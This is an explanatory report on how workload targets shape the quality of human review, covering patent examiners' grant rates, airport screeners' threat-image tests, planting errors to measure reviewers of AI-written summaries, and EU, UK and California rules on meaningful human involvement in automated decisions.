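An examiner reads the application and works out exactly what the inventor claims. She then searches the "prior art", meaning earlier patents and other publications, and writes a letter that accepts or rejects each claim. The applicant can amend the claims or argue, and she then grants the patent or issues a final rejection. This may take several years, but she spends an average of only about 19 hours on each application.

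The office sets an expected number of hours per application for each technology and divides it by a "position factor" that rises with the examiner's grade on the federal pay scale. USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025) lists a factor of 0.7 for GS-7, 1 for GS-12 and 1.35 for GS-14. In the study, an application about artificial intelligence had a standard allowance of 31.6 hours, so a GS-7 examiner got 45.1 hours and a GS-14 examiner got 23.4.

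The time allowed per application is a throughput target expressed in hours. Examiners earn credits for finished work, and the office compares these credits with the hours they worked in each two-week period. Examiners can average over their caseload, so one who spends five extra hours on a difficult application has to save five on others.

### Why granting takes less work

US law presumes that an application deserves a patent, and the examiner has to show otherwise. If she runs out of time before she can find and explain a ground for rejection, she is supposed to grant it. She can grant a patent with almost no written justification, but she has to support a rejection with evidence and reasoning, and usually has to answer a reply from the applicant's lawyer.

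Suppose someone applies to patent a ladder with a folding foot and a warning light. To reject it as not new, the examiner needs a single earlier document that describes the whole ladder. If there isn't one, she can still reject it as obvious, but she has to find, say, one patent for a folding foot and another for a light on scaffolding, and explain why an ordinary engineer would have combined them. With three hours less, she might find the first patent and miss the second. She would then have to grant the application, even though her standard for obviousness hasn't changed.

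Frakes and Wasserman think a hurried examiner is less likely to save time by writing a vague rejection than by granting the patent, because even a weak rejection takes longer to write than a grant and the applicant will probably contest it.

Time pressure should therefore produce too many grants at the patent office. At Cigna, refusing was the quick option, since doctors could reportedly sign 50 refusals in seconds. To predict the effect of a tighter target, an employer should first find out which decision takes reviewers less work.

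### The same examiner before and after promotion

The study covers 1.4 million applications filed in or after March 2001 and decided by July 2012. Frakes and Wasserman matched them to staff lists showing the grade and length of service of about 9,000 examiners. They estimated how each examiner's grant rate changed with promotion, allowing for office-wide changes from year to year. Because they compared examiners with their own earlier records, a naturally lenient examiner can't distort the result by reaching a high grade.

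| Grade | Hours, simple tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Grant rate compared with GS-7 | Same, adjusted for years of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +3.8 points | +2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
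| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

The grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points as the time allowed per application fell by about half. This is a large effect, given that the office granted 68 per cent of all applications in the study.

Examiners also seem to have searched less at higher grades. On average, examiners supplied 55 per cent of the prior art cited in a granted patent, and applicants supplied the rest. The examiner's share was about 5 percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7, or 2 points lower after adjusting for years of service. This share is a crude measure of searching because it also depends on how much the applicant cites, and it excludes applications that the examiner refused.

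Obviousness, the most time-consuming ground for rejection, made up a steadily smaller share of rejections as examiners were promoted, with a total drop of 5 percentage points from an average of 45 per cent. The other grounds levelled off instead of falling. This pattern is more informative because, if examiners had simply become more generous, there would be no particular reason for obviousness to fall most.

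### Experience, supervision or time

Examiners also gain experience as they are promoted, and might grant more applications because they get better at recognising good ones or because they care less. An earlier study by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat found that longer-serving examiners granted more, but it looked at 10,000 applications from a single month and had no data on promotions.

Frakes and Wasserman could separate the effect of experience from the effect of having less time because examiners don't all get promoted after the same number of years. If experience were the cause, an examiner's grant rate should keep rising while she stays at one grade. From GS-12 upwards, the rate jumped at each promotion and eventually fell in the years that followed. By the ninth year at GS-14, it was more than five percentage points lower than on arrival. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners learn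 to write rejections faster, until their next promotion cuts their time again. Higher pay doesn't explain the jumps either, since examiners also get raises within a grade, with no cut in hours.

Senior examiners do not appear to get better applications either. Supervisors generally assign applications at random among a small group of examiners working on the same technology. Frakes and Wasserman also checked two things an examiner can't influence, the applicant's size and whether the applicant had already filed abroad. Neither changed much as examiners were promoted from GS-11 upwards.

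Weaker supervision is a more serious rival explanation. At the last two promotions in the table, examiners gain the right to send out some and then all of their decisions without a senior colleague's signature. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors may have informally become less strict at those points. That would explain the observed pattern only if supervisors relaxed at each promotion and then gradually became stricter again, which seems unlikely.

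The evidence is weakest for the lowest grades. Only 16 per cent of examiners stayed at GS-7 for more than a year, so it is hard to separate the effect of their first promotion from the effect of their first year in the job. The study also measures the hours examiners were allowed, not the hours they spent. Still, the average examiner in the data went through nearly four of these promotions, and grant rates rose in all 37 technology groups, so a few unusual departments can't account for the result.

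### Whether the extra patents were mistakes

Junior examiners might refuse too many applications, in which case the extra grants by senior examiners would be corrections. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than those granted by GS-7 examiners. The average success rate was 44 per cent.

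The 7-point gap must considerably understate how much worse the extra patents were, because a GS-7 examiner would have granted most of the others too. If a quarter of GS-14 patents were extra ones, their success rate abroad would have to be 28 points below that of the rest to lower the average by 7. Failure abroad doesn't prove that a US patent is invalid, since the rules differ slightly and applicants sometimes give up for commercial reasons. But Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, reports that later challenges in the US also point to more mistakes among these patents. Rejections by examiners with less time were no more likely to be appealed, so the errors seem to have been mostly wrong grants, as expected from the difference in effort.

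Frakes and Wasserman calculate that the office would grant 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as many hours per application as a GS-7 examiner. Their calculation uses the larger estimates in the table. The estimates adjusted for experience would give a lower figure.

### The rush before the quota deadline

Frakes and Wasserman (2020) confirmed in *Procrastination at the Patent Office?* that examiners finish a substantial share of their reviews at the end of the two-week and quarterly periods over which the patent office measures output. The Commerce Department, which oversees the office, had worried that examiners were procrastinating and that quality suffered.

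The clustering alone doesn't prove either. When MedTech's employees sent dozens of queries on the last day of the month, they evidently did the work that day, but an examiner may have worked steadily on four applications for two weeks and submitted them together. Finding out whether the deadline harms review would require comparing the errors in an examiner's last-day decisions with those in her other decisions.

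A quota with a deadline leaves room for procrastination, as Frakes and Wasserman (2024) note in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*. The patent office now lists "submitting work regularly" among examiners' duties, but the category that includes this duty counts for 10 per cent of their rating, while production counts for 40 per cent.

### Whether more time would pay for itself

The patent office may be right to let some bad patents through. Lemley's *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* argues that examining every application thoroughly would cost more than having courts examine the few patents that matter, because very few are ever litigated or licensed and most sit unused.

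*Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2019) argues that more examination would save money. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling examiners' time would lower the grant rate by 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). Jotwell puts the cost of the extra examination at $660 million a year and the savings at over $900 million, counting only lower legal costs for obtaining and disputing patents.

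The estimated gain is small enough that it would disappear if the true savings were 30 per cent lower, and it depends on predicting how many lawsuits would be avoided. The estimate also leaves out some large effects that are hard to price. Competitors and customers would benefit from fewer invalid patents, but doubling the time per application would halve the number examined unless the office hired and trained thousands more people, and inventors would wait longer in the meantime. The USPTO says that cutting the wait by one week raises a US company's value by about $35,000 on average, though the office has an interest in that figure because it is trying to reduce its backlog.

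Frakes and Wasserman don't claim to know the ideal number of hours. They suggest that the office may favour speed too much because a backlog is easier to see and measure than the quality of examination. This is another example of the two-task problem.

### Higher targets and AI search tools

The USPTO gave examiners two more hours per application in 2010, and from October 2019 it gave more time to those with the smallest allowances, as it told senators. But by January 2025 a record 838,000 applications were waiting for a first decision, and in October 2025 the office raised its targets.

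Examiners now need to reach 100 per cent of their production target to be rated "fully successful", up from 95 per cent. The office also reduced some time credits. For example, examiners now need a supervisor's approval to get credit for more than one interview with the same applicant. For a GS-14 examiner in a field with a standard allowance of 27 hours, the target is 20 hours per application. At 95 per cent of the target, the examiner could take about 21 hours, so the new standard allows roughly an hour less. That is less than half the reduction in time that comes with a typical promotion, and if the earlier results still apply, its effect on grant rates would probably be around one percentage point or less.

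The new plan also raises the weight of quality in an examiner's rating from 30 to 40 per cent, the same as production. Supervisors must examine at least four decisions per examiner in depth each quarter, instead of two, and check every first letter from senior examiners before it goes out. This check partly restores the supervision that examiners used to lose on promotion, but it won't catch most mistaken grants made after the applicant has replied. It also gives supervisors much more to read.

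It is doubtful that these reviews work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2025 that supervisors' reviews probably made examiners' work look better than it was, according to its summary. Examiners in its focus groups said that production still drove their evaluations, according to IPWatchdog's *GAO Says USPTO Falls Short on Oversight, Patent Quality Efforts* (2025). Examiners could earn bonuses for output and timeliness but not for quality, according to *GAO report confirms systemic patent quality issues at USPTO* (2025) on Patent Progress, a site that campaigns on patent policy.

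The USPTO is also directing extra quality checks to areas whose statistics deviate most from the norm. The office says that statistics alone don't determine quality. But an examiner whose high refusal rate attracts attention may start granting doubtful applications to look more like her colleagues, even if her refusals were correct.

AI search tools could ease the pressure, since searching is one of the things examiners seem to cut when short of time. John Squires, the office's director, told Congress in March 2026 that AI could find prior art faster, according to New Kerala's *AI to Power Major US Patent System Overhaul, Says USPTO Chief*. If a tool saves the GS-14 examiner three hours, she has two more hours than before for the rest of the work, despite the higher target, but if it saves only half an hour, she has less time than before.

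There seem to be no published figures on how much time the tools save per application, or on whether examiners use that time to examine more carefully. The office's stated aims suggest that much of the saved time will go toward higher output. *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026) reports that Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said in October 2026 that AI agents could shorten the review process to one year. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (2026) lists wider use of AI search, higher output requirements and less training among the measures for reducing the backlog. Examiners and others told GAO that the last two could reduce quality and keep driving examiners out of the job.

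By August 2026 the backlog had fallen to about 756,000, but the average wait for a final decision had grown by 11 per cent since January 2025. Examiners were leaving at a rate of 7.6 per cent a year, up from 2.9 per cent in 2020. Losing senior examiners makes it harder for the office to raise output, because a GS-14 examiner has to produce nearly twice as much as a GS-7 recruit. GAO doubts that the office can bring the backlog below its goal of 599,000 before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave.

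The office could learn how the AI tools affect examination by giving them to some examiners first, leaving everyone's hours unchanged, and having specialists search for prior art that each group missed. But when GAO examined 14 of the office's pilot programmes in 2025, it found that the office had not evaluated the outcomes of seven to help decide whether to expand them.

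## Airport screeners and the planting of test images

The patent office has supervisors read a sample of examiners' decisions, but many airports test their checkers more directly. While security screeners look at X-ray images of baggage, software adds pictures of weapons to some of the images and counts how many the screeners find. This method, called a seeded test, gives an estimate of the catch rate.

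### How threat image projection works

In threat image projection, software picks cabin bags at random and inserts a stored X-ray picture of a threat, such as a knife, into their images. The screener doesn't know which images are tests. If she presses the button for a suspected threat, the software shows a message that the knife was fictional and records a hit. She then checks the image again without the knife, because the bag could also contain a real weapon. If she doesn't respond to the knife in time, the software shows a message that she missed a test and records a miss. Her score is the share of test items she found.

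Airports usually add a test item to between 1 and 4 per cent of bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The average screener took 345 tests every six months.

European rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise people for their scores.

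### Why people miss what they rarely see

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published the best-known experiment on rare targets in 2005. Participants searching simulated baggage images missed targets about four times as often when targets appeared in 1 per cent of the images instead of 50 per cent, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016). This tendency to miss rare targets more often is called the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rare has raised miss rates from around 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent across many tasks.

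People may miss more because they can no longer tell targets from clutter as well, or because they want more evidence before they report one. Psychologists separate the two with a pair of numbers calculated from the hit rate H (the share of targets reported) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of harmless images reported):

- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher criterion means that the searcher demands more evidence.

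Suppose a screener reports 90 per cent of weapons and 10 per cent of harmless bags, so her sensitivity (d′) is 2.56 and her criterion (c) is 0. If weapons become rare and her criterion rises to 0.8 while her sensitivity stays the same, she reports only 68 per cent of weapons and 2 per cent of harmless bags. The share of weapons she misses has about tripled, from 10 to 32 per cent, even though her eyesight and knowledge haven't changed.

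Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the criterion rose a great deal when targets were rare, while sensitivity didn't reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average shift may be exaggerated, but the direction was very consistent.

A higher criterion can even reduce the total number of mistakes. If ten of 1,000 bags contain a weapon, a screener using the original criterion misses one weapon and searches 99 bags needlessly. With the higher criterion, the screener misses about three weapons and searches 19 bags needlessly. That would be an improvement if both mistakes were equally bad, but a missed weapon is much worse.

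The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists failed attempts, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. The one that worked was inserting short bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

### Professionals and time pressure

Experience doesn't seem to prevent the criterion from shifting. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals in how far it shifted. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which newly trained airport screeners checked five sets of bags. Only the fourth set contained many weapons. The screeners found a larger share of the weapons in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

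The evidence from medicine is closer to ordinary work. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read just those 100 cases in a separate session, they missed 12 per cent, according to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*. A special session differs from a working day in other ways, so the rarity of cancer in normal screening may not explain the whole gap.

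The rarity of each type of target also affects how often people find it. In a baggage-screening game, players found 92 per cent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who often sees one kind of mistake may therefore still miss a rarer kind.

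European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month study in which 22 screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time and 19 others kept to the normal limit. With a light or average flow of bags, the longer sessions didn't lower the share of test items that screeners found. With a heavy flow, screeners sped up as the session went on and found fewer of the items. The screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, so the longest sessions came from people who felt able to continue.

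Buser and colleagues also describe an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94 per cent to 92 per cent after 20 minutes and 87 per cent after 30, so the share of test items they missed more than doubled, from 6 to 13 per cent. A throughput target for reviewers could have a similar effect.

### Whether the tests improve detection

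People tend to miss targets that rarely appear, so planting extra ones might help them find the real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* by having students search for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 per cent of ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that contained a T and gave feedback, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with no increase in false alarms.

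In a second experiment, students searched for two targets, a T and an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, students got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. Students looked first at shapes similar to the target that the researchers planted most often, but they didn't examine more of the display. Planting only images of guns might therefore not help airport screeners detect explosives.

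Reading planted images also takes time that reviewers could spend on other checks. In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read each breast X-ray, and a third decides if they disagree. Chen and Howe compared a laboratory version of this system with one in which a single person read each image and used the time saved to read planted ones. The planted images raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 per cent, so roughly four in ten images were planted. Participants seemed to find more targets, but they also raised more false alarms and showed no convincing gain in sensitivity. Chen and Howe had hoped to justify a clinical trial, but they decided not to recommend one.

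Feedback can also make detection worse. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even less willing to report a target when they got feedback after every trial, probably because most of the messages confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Threat image projection mostly avoids this problem, since a screener who correctly passes an ordinary bag gets no message. The tests might help screeners find real weapons that resemble the planted ones, but the case for using them to measure screeners' performance is stronger.

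### How far to trust the scores

Buser and colleagues checked the scores against nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people hired by the airport tried to take real prohibited items past the X-ray position. Screeners passed 79 per cent of these tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of passing, enough to raise a 79 per cent chance to about 85 per cent. The scores therefore reflect real detection ability but overstate it, because screeners found a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones.

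One reason is that screeners can sometimes recognise a test. In an earlier study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. The images also become familiar. The European airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images, each showing roughly 250 objects from four angles, and it replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. Average scores rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become better at finding weapons or had learned the images.

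Rewards and penalties give screeners a reason to raise their scores, and because the score counted hits but not false alarms, a screener could do this by stopping every doubtful bag. The queue would limit this, and Buser and colleagues don't report that anyone did it. Screeners of hold baggage don't see the passengers, so airports can also show them complete prepared images of harmless bags and measure false alarms. Managers could also improve the figures by leaving easy images in the library. The researchers recommend replacing the easiest ones once average scores approach 90 per cent.

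Scores for individuals are also noisy. Reliability is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them, and the usual advice is a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). At the airport, about 100 tests gave a reliability of 0.7, so 200 would give about 0.82. As scores rose and screeners became harder to tell apart, the number of tests needed for 0.8 increased from 159 to 324. In the last six months of the study, 82 per cent of screeners had taken fewer than that. Becker and colleagues report that screeners in the United States need remedial training if their monthly score is too low. At the European airport's pace, a screener would take fewer than 60 tests a month.

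Good scores also don't guarantee that a checkpoint works. In a 2015 internal test by the US Department of Homeland Security, 95 per cent of the dangerous items got through, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. That is far worse than the European airport's 21 per cent, but covert tests vary greatly in difficulty. The European screeners' odds of passing the hardest tests were about an eighth of their odds of passing the easiest, so someone who passed 90 per cent of the easiest would pass about half of the hardest. Covert tests can also cover body searches and manual bag checks, which projected images can't measure.

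### Planting errors in AI-assisted work

An employer could test its reviewers in much the same way. Suppose staff at a law firm check AI-written contract summaries. A manager takes a summary that two people have already verified, changes the notice period from 60 days to 90, and puts it in the queue. If the reviewer corrects the notice period, the software records a hit. If she approves the summary, the software records a miss, shows her the error and stops the summary from going to the client. Stopping approved errors is essential, particularly with code, where a planted bug could end up in the product.

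The low-prevalence effect would make such tests more useful as AI systems improve. If the error rate in the summaries fell from 5 to 1 per cent, reviewers would rarely find anything and might catch only 60 per cent of errors instead of 80. The number of missed errors per 1,000 summaries would then fall from ten to four. The clients would be better off, but a manager who assumed that reviewers still caught 80 per cent of errors would expect them to miss only two.

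The strength of the effect for text and code is uncertain. Nearly all the evidence comes from tasks in which people look at images, whereas a reviewer can spot a wrong notice period in a summary only by comparing it with the contract. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments with the opposite result, in which people who sorted items one at a time without feedback counted more and more borderline cases as the rare category. A reviewer who rarely sees a serious error might similarly start to flag trivial ones.

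Realistic errors are harder to plant in documents than realistic weapons are in baggage images. Airport staff know what a gun looks like, but an employer may not know which mistakes its AI system makes. The students' failure to improve on Os suggests that practice on wrong dates won't help reviewers much with missing clauses. The best errors to plant are probably real ones that the system made earlier and somebody caught. Planted errors also have to be clearly wrong, because reviewers may reasonably disagree about whether something is an error.

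Managers can tell staff about the programme, as long as staff can't identify the test items. The airport's screeners knew about the projected images, and Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted ones because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

### Estimating a catch rate from 40 planted errors

Suppose the law firm's reviewers check 2,000 summaries a month at six minutes each, and the manager adds 40 more, each with one planted error. The test items then make up about 2 per cent of the work, similar to the share at airports, and take four hours to review. If the reviewers find 28 of the 40 errors, their estimated catch rate is 70 per cent.

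The standard error of a share p measured on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here it is √(0.7 × 0.3/40), or about 7 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, from 56 to 84 per cent.

If the reviewers also found 35 real errors that month, and real errors are as hard to find as the planted ones, there were about 35/0.7 = 50 real errors, of which about 15 escaped. Using the two ends of the interval instead of 0.7 gives a range of about 7 to 28 escaped errors. If the planted errors were easier to find than the real ones, as they seem to be at the airport, this calculation underestimates the number that escaped.

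Forty plants are enough to distinguish a team that catches most errors from one that catches hardly any, but too few to detect a moderate decline. If the firm raised its output target and the reviewers then found 22 of the next 40, the catch rate would appear to fall by 15 points, but the interval for that change runs from a fall of 36 points to a rise of 6. Narrowing the interval for a single month's catch rate to 5 points either side would take about 320 plants, or eight months of combined results. Forty plants are also too few to rank individual reviewers, because each member of a team of eight would see only five.

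### Time, second readers and audits

The manager could measure the same team in three other ways:

| Measure | What it reveals | Reviewing time in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 planted errors | Catch rate for errors like those planted | 4 hours, plus making the plants | Plants may be too easy or too familiar |
| Time per item | Whether a proper check was possible | Almost none | Says little about attention or skill |
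| Blind second review of all 2,000 items | Errors that one reader found and the other missed | 200 hours | Both readers may miss the same errors |
| Slow audit of 300 approved items | Real errors that got through | 100 hours at 20 minutes each | Few errors found, so a wide interval |

Time per item is most useful at the extremes. Cigna's reported average of 1.2 seconds was enough to show that nobody had read the files. Once reviewers spend long enough to read an item, time is a poor guide to the catch rate. In Becker and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, planted targets raised the hit rate from 68 to 76 per cent, although students spent no longer on displays without a target. With planted targets, Chen and Howe's participants spent 23 seconds instead of 14 on images without a target, but their sensitivity did not clearly improve. If managers set a minimum time, reviewers can also meet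 it by leaving the document open.

In a blind second review, another person checks the same items without seeing the first reviewer's decision. Suppose the first reviewers found 35 errors, the second reviewers found 30, and both groups found 24 of the same errors. The first reviewers caught 24 of the second reviewers' 30, which suggests a catch rate of 80 per cent and a total of about 35/0.8 = 44 errors. This assumes that the errors the second reviewers found were no easier for the first reviewers to catch than the rest. But some errors are hard for everyone, and Chen and Howe cite earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first, so the true catch rate is probably below 80 per cent. Unlike the other measures, a full second review also corrects errors in everything the team produces that month.

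In an audit, someone slowly examines a random sample of approved items. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) places this in a layer of oversight above the everyday work. In its example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, radiologists use the tool to make diagnoses and a senior radiologist audits the decisions. Like reverts and incidents, an audit counts errors that got through, but it can find them before they cause trouble.

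If the auditor finds errors in three of the 300 approved summaries, about 1 per cent of approved summaries are faulty, or roughly 20 in the month. Reviewers caught 35, so they caught 35 of about 55 faulty summaries, or 64 per cent. However, the 95 per cent interval for the faulty share runs from 0.2 to 2.9 per cent, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 38 to 90 per cent. The audit takes 25 times as much reviewing time as the 40 plants and gives a much wider range, because nearly all the summaries the auditor checks have nothing wrong. Even if the audit found no errors, the faulty share could still be as high as about 1 per cent.

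Some auditing is still worthwhile because it can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. The manager can then plant similar errors in the next month's tests.

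## How laws and regulators judge whether a human review counts

Courts and regulators decide whether a person really took part in a decision mainly by looking at the reviewer's authority, competence and information, which an organisation can document with job descriptions and training records. They seldom have an estimate of how many errors reviewers catch, like the one the law firm gets by planting errors in contract summaries. Genuine review also requires enough time and no penalty for disagreeing, but these depend on workload, targets and pay, which legal texts rarely mention.

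### Token involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person affected explicitly consents. The organisation must then offer safeguards, which usually include the right to have a human step in.

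Under official EU guidance, a bank can't escape the rule by paying someone to click "confirm", even though the word "solely", read literally, would allow it. If an employee routinely applies computer-generated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as automated. Human involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

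The guidance sets no minimum time for a case, but a reviewer can't consider all the relevant data without time to read it. The Cigna doctor who had at most 9.5 seconds per claim would fail this test. An extreme workload can therefore show that a review was nominal, but an employer can't tell from the guidance whether four minutes would be enough.

### What the courts looked at

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The German court handling the case found that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the score was too low. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, the agency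 could avoid Article 22 because it did not refuse the loan itself, and the bank could not explain the score.

This ruling comes closer than the guidance to testing what reviewers do, because it depends on how often the decision follows the score. By the same reasoning, Poland's job centres would have struggled to show that their counsellors, who hardly ever changed a profile, made the decision. However, a low override rate doesn't prove that review is careless. An organisation worried about the ruling could also tell its staff to depart from the score more often, which might only add mistakes.

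In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the role of Uber's staff in deactivating several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious activity, that staff then investigated, and that at least two of them had to agree. A lower court had accepted this account, but the appeal court found too little evidence that the human role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge these employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before the decision. Requiring two people to agree didn't help Uber's case, since a second reviewer adds little if the company can't show what either person did.

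The case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, was simpler because there was no reviewer to assess. A lower court had found that Ola made some deductions from drivers' earnings with no human involvement. The appeal court ordered Ola to explain how its automated decisions used drivers' earnings profiles and fraud scores.

Uber lost partly because it had to prove that its review was real. Placing that burden on the company is useful because drivers have no access to its review records. But the two facts that counted against Uber concern competence and information, so a company could meet both objections with training certificates and a phone call to each driver, and still give its staff far too many cases.

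### The EU AI Act and its later dates

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of every "high-risk" system, a category that includes many tools for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stay aware of automation bias.

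As adopted, Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A regulator could interpret "support" to include enough time. But the article also leaves organisations free to organise their own resources and activities in carrying out the oversight, so an employer could argue that staffing and targets are its own decision.

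Neither article applies yet to high-risk systems. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A private employer that buys a hiring tool in 2026 and does not change its design may therefore never have to meet these requirements.

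The amendment also softened a duty that affects reviewers' competence. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had adequate AI literacy, and now they only have to take measures to support it. But the amended Act also requires the European Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. The Commission could use them to explain that the "support" Article 26 requires for reviewers includes a manageable caseload.

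Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions, may change too. The EDPB, the board of EU data-protection regulators, says in its notice *115th Plenary meeting* that the proposed changes need clarifying to be meaningful and legally sound.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK and California

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO, explains what counts as meaningful. According to *Automated decision making*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the reviewer must look at the decision while it can still be changed, be able to alter it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take the relevant data into account.

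The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a recruitment example in which a hiring manager weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. Only the first decision had meaningful human involvement.

The difference can amount to many hours of work. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, and the manager reads the 20 applications with the highest scores and rejects the other 380 with one click. Giving each of those 380 even three minutes would take 19 hours. The manager could instead treat the rejections as automated. UK law now allows this in most cases, as long as the employer tells candidates, lets them challenge the decision and provides a person to reconsider it on request. This is more honest than a nominal review, but it protects only candidates who complain, and probably few do, judging by the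 insurers' appeal figures.

Many employers seem to have chosen neither option. The ICO found that they often described their recruitment tools as supporting human decisions when no human was meaningfully involved, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also reports evidence of inconsistent practice. Some of these employers may have misunderstood the law, but a vague test also lets employers decide unclear cases in their own favor.

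California's privacy regulations define human involvement more precisely. The person must know how to interpret the technology's output, must review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the technology counts as having replaced human decision-making. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use such technology for important decisions about lending, housing, jobs or health care must tell people in advance and generally let them opt out or appeal the decision to a person.

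A separate California law, SB 1120, has applied to health insurers since January 2025. It bars software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or other professional competent in the clinical issue may make those decisions, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Signing a batch of refusals on medical grounds without opening the files would break this rule. The insurer must also periodically review the tool's performance and outcomes. This requirement comes closer to measuring errors than any of the definitions of human involvement do.

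### How far the tests reach workload, targets and pay

| Rule | Closest it comes to workload | Closest it comes to targets and pay | If the review falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and EU guidance | Reviewer considers all relevant data | Reviewer has real influence | Decision is automated, and banned unless an exception applies |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Reviewer has "necessary support" | Reviewer has authority | Possible fine |
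| UK GDPR and draft guidance | Reviewer considers relevant data | Reviewer can alter the outcome | Decision is automated, and safeguards apply |
| California privacy regulations | Reviewer analyses output and other information | Reviewer has authority to change the decision | Notice and opt-out or appeal rules apply |
| California SB 1120 | Professional considers the patient's circumstances | Software may not replace the professional's decision | Refusal breaks state law |

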